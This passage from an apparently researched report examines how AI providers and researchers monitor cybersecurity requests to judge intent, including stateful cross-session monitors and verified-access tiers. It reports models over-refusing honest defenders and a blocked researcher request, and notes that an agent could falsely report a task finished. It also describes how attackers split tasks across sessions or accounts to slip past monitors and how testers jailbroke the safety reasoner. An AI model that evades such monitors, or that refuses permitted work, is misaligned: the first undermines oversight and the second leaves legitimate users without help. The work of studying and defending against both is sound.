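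But admitting a harmful purpose deserves more weight than claiming to have permission. Hardly any honest user says they want to steal from a stranger, so a user who says so has given strong evidence of malice. A provider can refuse people who make such admissions without trusting everyone who claims to have permission. If it relied only on the five ratings, it would ignore the admissions as well as the claims.

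The content of a request alone cannot show whether the user has permission. Two people might send the same request to test a company's login system, one with a signed contract and the other without. The five ratings would be identical, so the provider would have to help both or neither. Anthropic refuses both by default when the work is high-risk. In February, OpenAI was more willing to help both and watch what they did. Even a better classifier could not tell the two apart, so the provider has to look beyond the request, for example by verifying users' identities or by asking a customer about flagged prompts, as Google Cloud staff may do.

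Rating requests one at a time also misses harmful combinations. If a provider blocks only requests that would make at least a "meaningful" contribution to an attack, a user can send any number of "minimal" ones without being blocked. Blocking those too would block programmers' requests to check their own code for common vulnerabilities, a routine task that the framework rates as minimal.

OpenAI lists this among the risks its safeguards leave open and calls it "under-studied". It also concluded that the most serious security risks are best assessed by looking at whole operations, which requires a provider to consider a user's earlier requests along with the latest one.

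## How do providers judge intent from a pattern of requests?

OpenAI has published the most detailed explanation of how a provider judges intent from a pattern of requests. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described a system that checks requests and answers while the model works and keeps a running record of each account. OpenAI published the system's steps but withheld details that might help attackers, including the thresholds.

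### From a flagged request to an account's record

Suppose someone asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for help developing a complex exploit for a flaw in a server program. A fast classifier checks whether the text concerns computer security, not whether it is dangerous. OpenAI set this classifier to catch at least 90% of security content in test traffic that resembled real use. Only text it labels as security-related goes on to the next check.

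The exploit request then goes to OpenAI's "safety reasoner", a language model that reasons about the text before classifying it as low-risk dual-use, high-risk dual-use or harmful action. The reasoner also checks the model's answers and its tool calls, which are the instructions an agent sends to other programs. A complex exploit would probably count as high-risk dual-use. Depending on the classification, the system can show the answer, withhold it, or send the work to a less capable model.

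The result also affects the account, because OpenAI tracks each account's total risk over time and records "strikes" against it. Flagged Codex sessions trigger a deeper automated analysis, and people review certain high-risk cases. OpenAI then weighs how much real harm the account's activity could cause and what the user appears to intend. If it sees signs of malice or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes", it may act against high-risk dual-use work that it would otherwise tolerate.

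OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, adds several measures to the ones from February. Arranged roughly from mild to severe, OpenAI may:

- send a request to a less capable model, or let the user retry a blocked request on one
- warn the user
- monitor the account more closely
- prompt the user to apply for verified access, which means fewer restrictions for people who have proved their identity and described their security work
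- block more of the account's requests
- remove access to the most advanced security capabilities
- suspend or ban the account.

The choice among these measures depends on the product and the circumstances. OpenAI doesn't describe a fixed order, so it could presumably ban a sufficiently alarming account right away. It also monitors verified users, who can lose their status if they frequently ask for help with harmful actions.

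### How often the monitor is wrong

OpenAI tested the safety reasoner, a monitor, on deliberately hard examples. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have caught, but its precision was 37.1%, so nearly two in three of the prompts it flagged did not belong in the high-risk or harmful categories. The same was true of about three in four of the answers it flagged.

The error rate in ordinary traffic will be different, because precision depends on two things that a hard test changes. One is the share of prompts that really belong in the flagged categories, p. The other is the share of the remaining prompts that the monitor flags by mistake, f. With r for recall:

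precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

OpenAI gives neither p nor f for its test, so the prompt counts in this example are invented. Suppose the test had 1,000 prompts, and 100 of them belonged in the flagged categories. The monitor would catch 78 of those. For its precision to be 37.1%, it would also have to flag about 132 of the other 900 prompts, or about 15%.

The published figures don't show how often the monitor's flags would be correct in ordinary traffic. Suppose only one security prompt in 1,000 there belongs in those categories. If the monitor still flagged 15% of the rest, about one flag in 190 would be correct. But most ordinary prompts are much easier to judge than the ones in the test. A question about installing a patch, for example, is very different from a borderline request for an exploit. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one ordinary prompt in 1,000, about 44% of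 its flags would be correct, a higher share than in the test.

They also measure whether the monitor recognises high-risk content, not whether it recognises intent. Security experts labelled the examples by their content, so a flag counts as correct if the text is high-risk, whoever wrote it. This includes a flag on an authorised penetration tester who asks for a complex exploit. Even with perfect precision, OpenAI would still have to separate testers from intruders among the flagged users.

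The figures for GPT-5.6 cover the whole system, including cases the topic classifier failed to pass on. OpenAI reports that the system caught 80.6% of the security cases overall, 74.9% of prompts and 79.8% of answers. The last two figures are a little lower than February's, but they come from a different test, which mixed borderline cases from real traffic, synthetic examples, and conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to find.

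OpenAI doesn't report precision for GPT-5.6, so these results show how much the system missed but not how many acceptable requests it stopped. That omission matters more than it did in February, because OpenAI estimates that the security safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI concedes that these safeguards can also get in the way of honest users. Some of the increase must be real misuse that earlier systems let through, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without a precision figure.

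In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rates the reasoner as comparable to the one it used with GPT-5.5. It gave the same rating for GPT-5.6, so whatever improved over the summer was probably in other parts of the system.

A determined person can also avoid being flagged. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for methods that would reliably get prohibited material past the reasoner, and OpenAI counted six complete successes. Britain's AISI found such methods for security requests in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Most clean records belong to honest people, but a skilled attacker will also try to keep one, so a clean record is only modest evidence of good intent.

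### What changed by September 2026

A language model computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, as it produces text. In July OpenAI began using classifiers that analyze these numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family. The classifiers detect patterns suggesting that the model may be about to produce harmful content. When they detect one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each.

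These classifiers give the provider another way to notice a dangerous answer, and can do so before the user has received all of it. The activations reflect what the model is processing, not what the user intends, so they would be the same for an honest tester and an intruder who typed the same words in the same conversation.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with an alternative refusal boundary that it switches on for accounts it has assessed as higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security help it would normally give. In July, OpenAI could already have its filters block more of a suspect account's requests, but now the model itself answers such accounts differently. The lower-cost GPT-6 models released later in September use GPT-5.6's safeguards, so they apparently lack this option.

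The monitors also use more context for higher-risk accounts. OpenAI says this is part of an effort to improve how its safeguards handle evidence from multiple conversations. Its list of threats for Astra includes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", the harmful combination that Pramod and colleagues describe.

OpenAI adjusted its refusals again in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the company changed both models' boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became easier to jailbreak. The change concerns the request, not the account's history.

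Stricter limits on suspect accounts are a sensible response to weak evidence. An honest user loses some help but keeps the account, which is much less harmful than a ban. But this harm will fall mostly on people such as penetration testers and vulnerability researchers, because their normal work sets off the monitor. OpenAI doesn't explain in its description of enforcement how long the stricter limits last or what would end them.

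Closer monitoring can also appear to confirm the suspicion that prompted it. A provider that examines a longer stretch of someone's activity will find more to flag as suspicious, even if the person's behaviour hasn't changed. If it counts those flags in the same way as flags from ordinary monitoring, the person's behaviour will seem to be getting worse. The fair comparison is with the accounts of honest security professionals that the provider has monitored just as closely.

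OpenAI warned before the launch that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. An interruption doesn't always mean that the company suspects the user, because Astra has another monitor that looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions and can pause a task over something the model did unprompted.

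### One user or a whole organisation

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. Those products send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. OpenAI then sees a single customer account, even though thousands of people may be using it.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers this situation. A customer can attach a safety identifier, a label unique to each of its users, to its requests. If suspicious security activity passes OpenAI's thresholds and the customer has not supplied identifiers, the entire organisation may temporarily lose access to the model. If the customer has supplied them, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. For organisation-wide suspensions, OpenAI mentions a review while access is limited but does not promise a warning.

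The software that sent the requests receives an error identifying OpenAI's cybersecurity policy as the cause. Anyone who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask its support staff to restore access before a seven-day period ends. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through the model's answer.

Suppose a company's coding assistant has 5,000 users, and one of them tries to break into a stranger's server. User identifiers let OpenAI act against that person without cutting off the other 4,999, who could otherwise lose the assistant too.

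User identifiers also make the evidence better. Without them, the questions of 5,000 programmers could look like one person asking about most stages of an intrusion, even if no programmer had asked about more than one or two. Separating the requests by user removes that false pattern and makes a real one easier to see, because an intruder's requests are no longer mixed with everyone else's.

But OpenAI relies on the customer to assign the identifiers properly. If a person opens two accounts with the coding-assistant company, the company may assign them two identifiers, and OpenAI would see two users with the requests split between them.

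### Investigation at Anthropic and Google

Automated monitors produce leads that someone then has to investigate. At Anthropic, a Threat Intelligence team does this. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that in every case the team disrupted the activity, and the company then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

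When Anthropic investigated the Russian espionage group that kept rebuilding its malicious software, it had evidence of who the group was and whom it targeted. Anthropic found that the group's attack methods and choice of targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, and that one operator spoke Russian and used a recognisable online name. It matched these details to public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. It also identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. These were mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and included ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group had copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. No plausible client could have authorised all of this, so Anthropic didn't have to infer the group's purpose from the technical help it requested.

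Anthropic writes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that used to take a well-funded team. Skilled work once pointed investigators towards a state agency, but now it may come from one person with good AI agents. Sophistication was never much use for telling attackers from defenders, since the best defenders are highly skilled too.

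Google's threat reports, which supplied several of the cases above, describe a similar routine. Staff in Google's cloud business may also ask a customer about flagged prompts. This simple step is valuable because a security company can reply with the name of a client and the dates of a test. A criminal can invent both, but it is much easier to check whether a client is real than to check what someone intends.

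All these reports come from investigations that found misuse. They don't show how many flagged accounts belonged to honest people, or how long those people waited for an answer.

### The signals providers name

Providers disclose the kinds of signal they use to judge intent but not how they combine them. Each kind of signal has at least one innocent explanation. OpenAI says its thresholds vary by product and will keep changing.

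| Signal | Who names it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or answers in a high-risk or harmful category | OpenAI | An authorised penetration test |
| Repeated attempts to combine exploits or to research vulnerabilities on a large scale | OpenAI | A company examining its own products |
| Escalation towards harmful outcomes | OpenAI | A course that moves from basic to advanced material |
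| Speed, volume and activity over time | Anthropic, in its 2025 espionage case | Automated tests for several clients |
| The choice of targets and actions against live systems | Anthropic | A contract with each owner |
| Links to machines or email addresses known from earlier attacks | Microsoft and OpenAI | A shared server, or an account that someone has stolen |

Some innocent explanations are more likely than others. Thousands of students take courses that get harder, so increasingly difficult questions are weak evidence of bad intent. Hardly anyone holds contracts with a dozen foreign ministries, so requests that target that many are stronger evidence. OpenAI also lists "signs of malicious intent" as grounds for action without explaining what they are. An outright admission is an obvious example, but the term could cover much more.

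### Risk and intent

Most of these signals are evidence of risk, which is the harm someone could do with the model's help and is separate from their intent. A vulnerability researcher can present a high risk without having any bad intentions, while an incompetent criminal who asks for a well-known scanning tool has bad intentions but presents little risk.

How sure a provider should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an action prevents harm worth b if the user is an attacker and does damage worth c if the user is honest, and let q be the probability that the user is an attacker. The action does more good than harm on average when q × b is greater than (1 − q) × c, which means when:

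q > c ÷ (b + c)

A quick review does very little harm to an honest user. If the harm it could prevent is 99 times as great, a review is justified when the probability that the user is an attacker exceeds 1%. The accounts with four weak signals in the earlier worked example, at 1.6%, would qualify. A ban requires a probability above 50% if wrongly banning an honest person is as bad as failing to ban an attacker, and above 67% if it is twice as bad. The accounts that also showed the strong signal, at 62%, would meet the first threshold for a ban but not the second.

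Under the formula, a provider should ban people who are almost certainly innocent if the possible harm is great enough. If that harm is 1,000 times as great as the harm from a wrongful ban, the threshold falls below 0.1%, and the provider should ban everyone in the example who asked a security question.

This is a good argument for withholding the most dangerous help from all unverified users, as Anthropic does with high-risk work, but not for banning people. Unlike a general restriction, a ban for misuse treats a particular person as a wrongdoer, and the size of the harm that someone else might do is no evidence against that person. OpenAI's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts falls between the two. It singles people out without removing their access, and a provider can reasonably impose it on evidence too weak for a ban.

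A provider can sometimes act without judging intent, because a lack of permission can be enough to break its rules. OpenAI, for example, forbids dual-use work that users carry out with malicious intent, but also work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The Portuguese speaker in Talos' logs, who tested passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that its address did not belong to the target, may have been a careless consultant or a criminal. Either way, the logs are fairly good evidence that the user went beyond any permission they had, and a provider could restrict the account for that without deciding which they were. Permission is also easier to check than intent, because a system's owner can confirm whether a test was authorised.

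Even clear proof of an attack may point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a criminal who stole a company's key for an AI service and spent about three weeks using it to attack other organisations. An investigator reading that traffic would have found evidence of crime in a victim's account. The sensible response is to cancel the key and warn its owner. OpenAI's list of threats for Astra includes stolen identities of trusted users for much the same reason.

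Intent is hardest to judge when a user only asks questions. If the user names no target and runs no agent, the provider has no system owner to contact and no action whose authorisation it could check. The questions may cover every stage of an intrusion, but so will those of a student near the end of a security course. Such a record can justify a review, a warning or more cautious answers, but a ban requires further evidence, such as an admission, a link to a known attack or an attempt to break into somebody's system.

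## Can monitoring find a pattern spread over many sessions or accounts?

Many monitors judge each conversation separately and keep no record of earlier ones. Researchers have shown that people can spread a harmful task over several conversations or accounts so that each one looks harmless. A monitor of this kind then has almost nothing to detect, however accurate it is.

The alternative is stateful monitoring, which uses a record of earlier activity to judge new requests. OpenAI already uses one version, a running record of each account's risk. Researchers have published several other designs since 2025, and they give more detail about how these work and how often they fail than providers give about their own.

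### What a monitor of single conversations misses

Monitors have become quite good at detecting misuse within one conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's activations as the model processes each fragment of text. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. The classifier takes earlier messages into account, but only those in the same conversation.

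Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a monitor misses when the evidence is spread over several sessions. They ran three detectors on 336 test cases. All three used the same language model and differed only in what the model read and how they combined its judgements. When a detector judged each session separately, 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks.

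Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, starts from a list of the parts that each kind of attack requires, written by experts. A language model reads the answers a user received in each session and marks which parts they supplied. The detector then combines the sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Magnet keeps a list of the attack parts a user has obtained across all sessions so far. Each part counts once, however often the user obtains it, and harmless sessions add nothing to the list. Magnet flags the user when the list contains a large enough share of the parts of any one attack. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, and its published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct.

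The third detector kept only the 20 messages across a user's sessions that most resembled parts of an attack. It caught 72.0%, nearly as many as Magnet, so most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions.

Magnet ignores users' stated purposes because anyone can write an innocent explanation. That makes it harder to fool, but a consultant hired to test a company's staff with fake phishing emails would collect the same parts as a criminal. The harmless test cases were ordinary chats and failed attacks, so the results don't show how often Magnet would flag such a consultant. Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and the study covered only two, one unrelated to computers.

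*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested the simple approach of giving a capable model the whole log and asking it to look for attacks. The share of attacks the model caught was roughly half as large when the evidence was visible only across sessions as it was on an easier set. The logs fitted comfortably within the amount of text the model could read, so it had all the evidence but failed to connect it. A model that received only a ranked selection of up to 50 messages did better on both sets. Each set had just 54 scenarios, and all the tests used one family of models, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

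### Remembering one user's requests

Brown and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that answers to harmless-looking questions can add up to harmful help. They also argued that if no single request reveals the misuse, a provider should judge users instead of requests.

The researchers first showed how hard it is to judge the requests one by one. They trained a classifier on examples of the same kind of misuse it would have to detect, which is close to the best case for a defender. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The classifier scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreak prompts, but only 0.76 on the harmless-looking parts of harmful tasks.

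They then gave the monitor a memory. For each user, it stored up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400, and a language model read them together before deciding whether the user was harmful. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the stronger of two models but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the weaker one, probably because the stronger model was better at connecting the stored requests. Because the memory keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the latest ones, a busy week of ordinary work doesn't push out an important request.

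This approach works less well when harmful requests are a small share of a user's history, because the monitor then wrongly flags many more honest users for each attacker it catches. It also needs users to stay on one account, because the monitor keeps a separate memory for each account, even if one person uses three. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes an attacker time and money, particularly if the provider checks payment details or identity, and that switching may itself look unusual. These are good reasons to expect that some attackers will stay on one account, but not to expect that the most capable ones will.

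### Comparing requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tackle the problem of multiple accounts by comparing requests from all users. Their monitor has the same lead author as the 2025 design but doesn't need to know which accounts belong together. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
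2. Another program converts the same text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group of similar requests. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious members, whichever accounts they came from.
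4. If the request looks fairly suspicious by itself, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious members, a language model reads the request alongside those members and decides whether to allow it. Other requests go straight through.

A group qualifies for the last step if its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold T, provided each of them is above a set minimum:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > T

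Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, k is 4 and T is 1.8. Four accounts each send a request that scores 0.5, well below the refusal threshold. If the four requests are similar enough to be grouped together, their total of 2.0 exceeds T and triggers a review.

Grouping also makes the system fast enough to use while people wait for answers. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 500 groups, the system compares a new request with the 500 group centres instead of with every conversation. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because the reviewing model never read them.

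To test the monitor, the researchers had AI agents attempt security challenges through several accounts at once. They hid these campaigns among conversations from coding and web-browsing agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

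| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate | Wrong flags per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
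| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

The stateful monitor performed better than the standard one. With 100 harmless conversations to each harmful one, it caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred for the same number of mistakes. At the stricter setting, it caught as many campaigns with fewer than half the mistakes. It also stopped attacks sooner. On the paper's measure of how long the slowest detections take, it needed 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns.

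### What the false-positive rate means in practice

Providers handle so many conversations that even a 1.47% false-positive rate produces many errors. In a million harmless conversations, the monitor would wrongly flag 0.0147 × 1,000,000 = 14,700.

The number of correct flags depends on how much misuse there is. One simulated stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of the harmless ones, so even if it also refused every harmful one, about 60% of the conversations it interrupted would be harmless. With one harmful conversation for every 10,000 harmless ones, a ratio that is also invented, a million harmless conversations would come with 100 harmful ones. The monitor would then make at least 147 wrong flags for each correct one.

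A provider could reduce the damage by sending the flagged conversations to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them. But if a person spent five minutes on each of the 14,700 conversations, the reviews would take 1,225 hours, or about 30 working weeks for one reviewer.

The rate could also be different in real use. The harmless background consisted mainly of programming and web tasks, so it gives little evidence of how often the monitor would flag penetration testers, who would presumably set it off much more often than programmers do. Real traffic is also far more varied than a collection of test conversations. The researchers found that the monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless background grows very large, and most providers probably have a far higher ratio of harmless to harmful use than 100 to 1.

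The harmful side of the test was artificial too. The agents were solving the sort of challenges that students and professionals use for practice, and the researchers treated these as forbidden to have something realistic to detect. They say they are not claiming that a model should refuse such challenges, and they warned the reviewing model in its instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The results therefore show that the monitor can recognise related security work from several accounts, but not that it can tell a criminal group from a team of honest testers who have divided up a job.

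Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They found that related requests could end up in separate groups, which delayed review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in the memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems.

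The exercise also showed that the monitor catches some jailbreaks it wasn't designed for, because people reuse variations of the same prompt across sessions, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within a single conversation helped only at the beginning. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works very hard to hide a task can still conceal the evidence and complete at least part of the task.

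### Honest users also act in groups

A monitor that looks for groups of similar requests will find many innocent ones. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) gives the examples of hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline and a company whose scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. The study is about a different kind of misuse, in which many accounts collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. But it used real chat logs, into which Khilar inserted artificial campaigns of 50 accounts.

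Khilar's monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the 17 weeks set aside for the final test, with false alarms in about 2% of cases. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none. However, the campaign accounts inserted into each sample made up 14% to 50% of it. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that could catch the campaigns while keeping false alarms acceptably low, and fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

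Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only when its accounts look more unusual together than any group of honest users does that week. A short piece of mathematics shows what happens when they don't. Let π be the chance that an honest group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a given week, α the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a week, and β the chance that the monitor catches the campaign. The monitor can't tell the two groups apart, so it also flags the honest group with probability β. False alarms from that group alone therefore occur in a share π × β of weeks, which must not exceed α:

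β ≤ α ÷ π

If such an honest group appears in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of 100, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the honest group's requests don't differ from the campaign's. Security work has many groups like this, including testing companies, university courses and the teams that respond to a break-in. Khilar found a similar problem in monitoring for attempts to copy a model. Harmless groups that used three or ten accounts only to measure a model's performance triggered the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as copying campaigns did.

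If there is a small difference, a monitor can find it eventually, but it may need a long time. The best possible test takes, on average, about this many weeks:

ln(1/α) ÷ D

D measures how much the weekly scores with a campaign differ from those without one. With α at 1%, detection takes about 4.6 weeks when D is 1, and halving D doubles that to 9.2 weeks. Copying a model can take that long, but an intruder in Anthropic's September report with one stolen credential took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

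Khilar's results are more encouraging when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's total. This was a best case, because Khilar knew the size of the campaign and used knowledge of the test data to set the thresholds. Still, it suggests that once a shared payment card or a known attacker's server has identified the first few accounts, comparing requests can help find the others. Such evidence identified the first accounts in several of the cases that Microsoft and OpenAI reported.

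### Flags that come at the wrong time

Most of these tests count an attack as caught if the monitor flags it at any point. But a flag that comes after an intruder has copied a company's data can't bring the data back, and one that comes at the first ordinary request would stop honest users as well. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window. It opens at E, the point where an AI agent first commits to doing something harmful, and closes at X, the action that completes the user's harmful goal. The monitor's first flag, at message t, counts only if:

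E ≤ t ≤ X

In one of their examples, a 72-message conversation, the window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email, to message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The agent drafted the email at message 14, but a flag there would count as early.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial conversations, some of which contained a harmful task divided into smaller requests. Several monitors scored very well overall on these divided tasks, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96, but their timing was much worse. The table gives results for four of them, using thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

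| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest action, without the earlier conversation | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the earlier conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations from the conversation, chosen in an earlier step | 93% | 50% |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A provider would also struggle to accept false flags on 10% of harmless conversations, or 100,000 per million harmless conversations.

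Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 that came well before the window and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target. Two were on steps that were already harmful, which means the label was late, and one was on a conversation with nothing harmful in it yet. So most early flags were on relevant activity and might be useful to a provider trying to prevent an attack. When the researchers counted flags up to four messages early as well timed, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

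Early flags do more harm in security work because honest people do much of the same preparation as attackers. The monitors also often flagged conversations that never became harmful. When the researchers rewrote harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them with most of the models tested.

One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions, so real conversations may be easier or harder to judge. Each divided task also stayed within a single conversation. Monitoring would be harder if the pieces were spread over several sessions, because the monitor would have to find them before it could judge the timing.

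Better labels may improve the timing of alerts. Alfano and colleagues trained their classifier on separate passages of a conversation so that it could learn to raise an alert during a harmful request and drop it if the model refused. A passage can include the agent's reasoning before a harmful action, so the provider may be able to stop the agent before it acts.

The harm window applies much better to agents than to people who only ask questions. If someone asks general security questions and uses the answers elsewhere, the model may never commit to anything harmful, in which case there is no harm window.

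## What must legitimate researchers do, and what does it cost them?

Safeguards that can't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers will block some defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer verified access to security professionals who can prove their identity.

### Blocked work

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), the security researcher Graham Helton described asking Claude Code to pick out interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their work. Anthropic's system blocked the request as a violation of the company's usage policy and pointed him to its verification programme. He applied and got approval a few days later. Both attackers and people who maintain code repositories take an interest in anything that runs automatically.

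Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse honest defenders, using the 2,390 requests from a student defence competition. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 at 6.6%. Refusals varied widely by task, and the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means tightening a system's settings against attack, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about log analysis.

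Mentioning permission seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. The effect is less certain than it looks because the overall rates imply that only about 6% of requests contained such a claim, so the higher figure is based on roughly 30 refusals. Students may also have mentioned permission mostly when they wanted something sensitive. Rewording refused requests to leave out the claim lowered the rate to 13.7%, but if the researchers reran only the refused requests, some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without rewording.

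All three models date from 2024, and the refusal count includes vague answers that avoided useful detail. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for later models, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models.

When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defensive agent may have nobody available to do either, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished.

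Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it knew the model's wide safety margin, which blocks some harmless work, would frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. A classifier it added in June flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user may still get an answer.

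Anthropic relaxed the safeguards about two months later. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These measures differ because some interventions stop real misuse. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets people use Fable to look for vulnerabilities, though requests for penetration testing or exploit writing still go to an Opus model. Anthropic doesn't say how often interventions happened before the change, so researchers can't work out how often to expect them now.

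Providers have a commercial reason to keep reducing these errors. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when it was split into three tiers. All three reduce the security safeguards on recent Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. People who only review code, patch known flaws or sort through alerts don't need to join.

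| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
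| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access mainly have to show who they are. Individuals need a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. All applicants describe their security work, but Anthropic doesn't ask for a certificate or a track record at this tier.

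Red Team Access requires evidence of competence and stricter controls, including background checks and devices that the organisation manages. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

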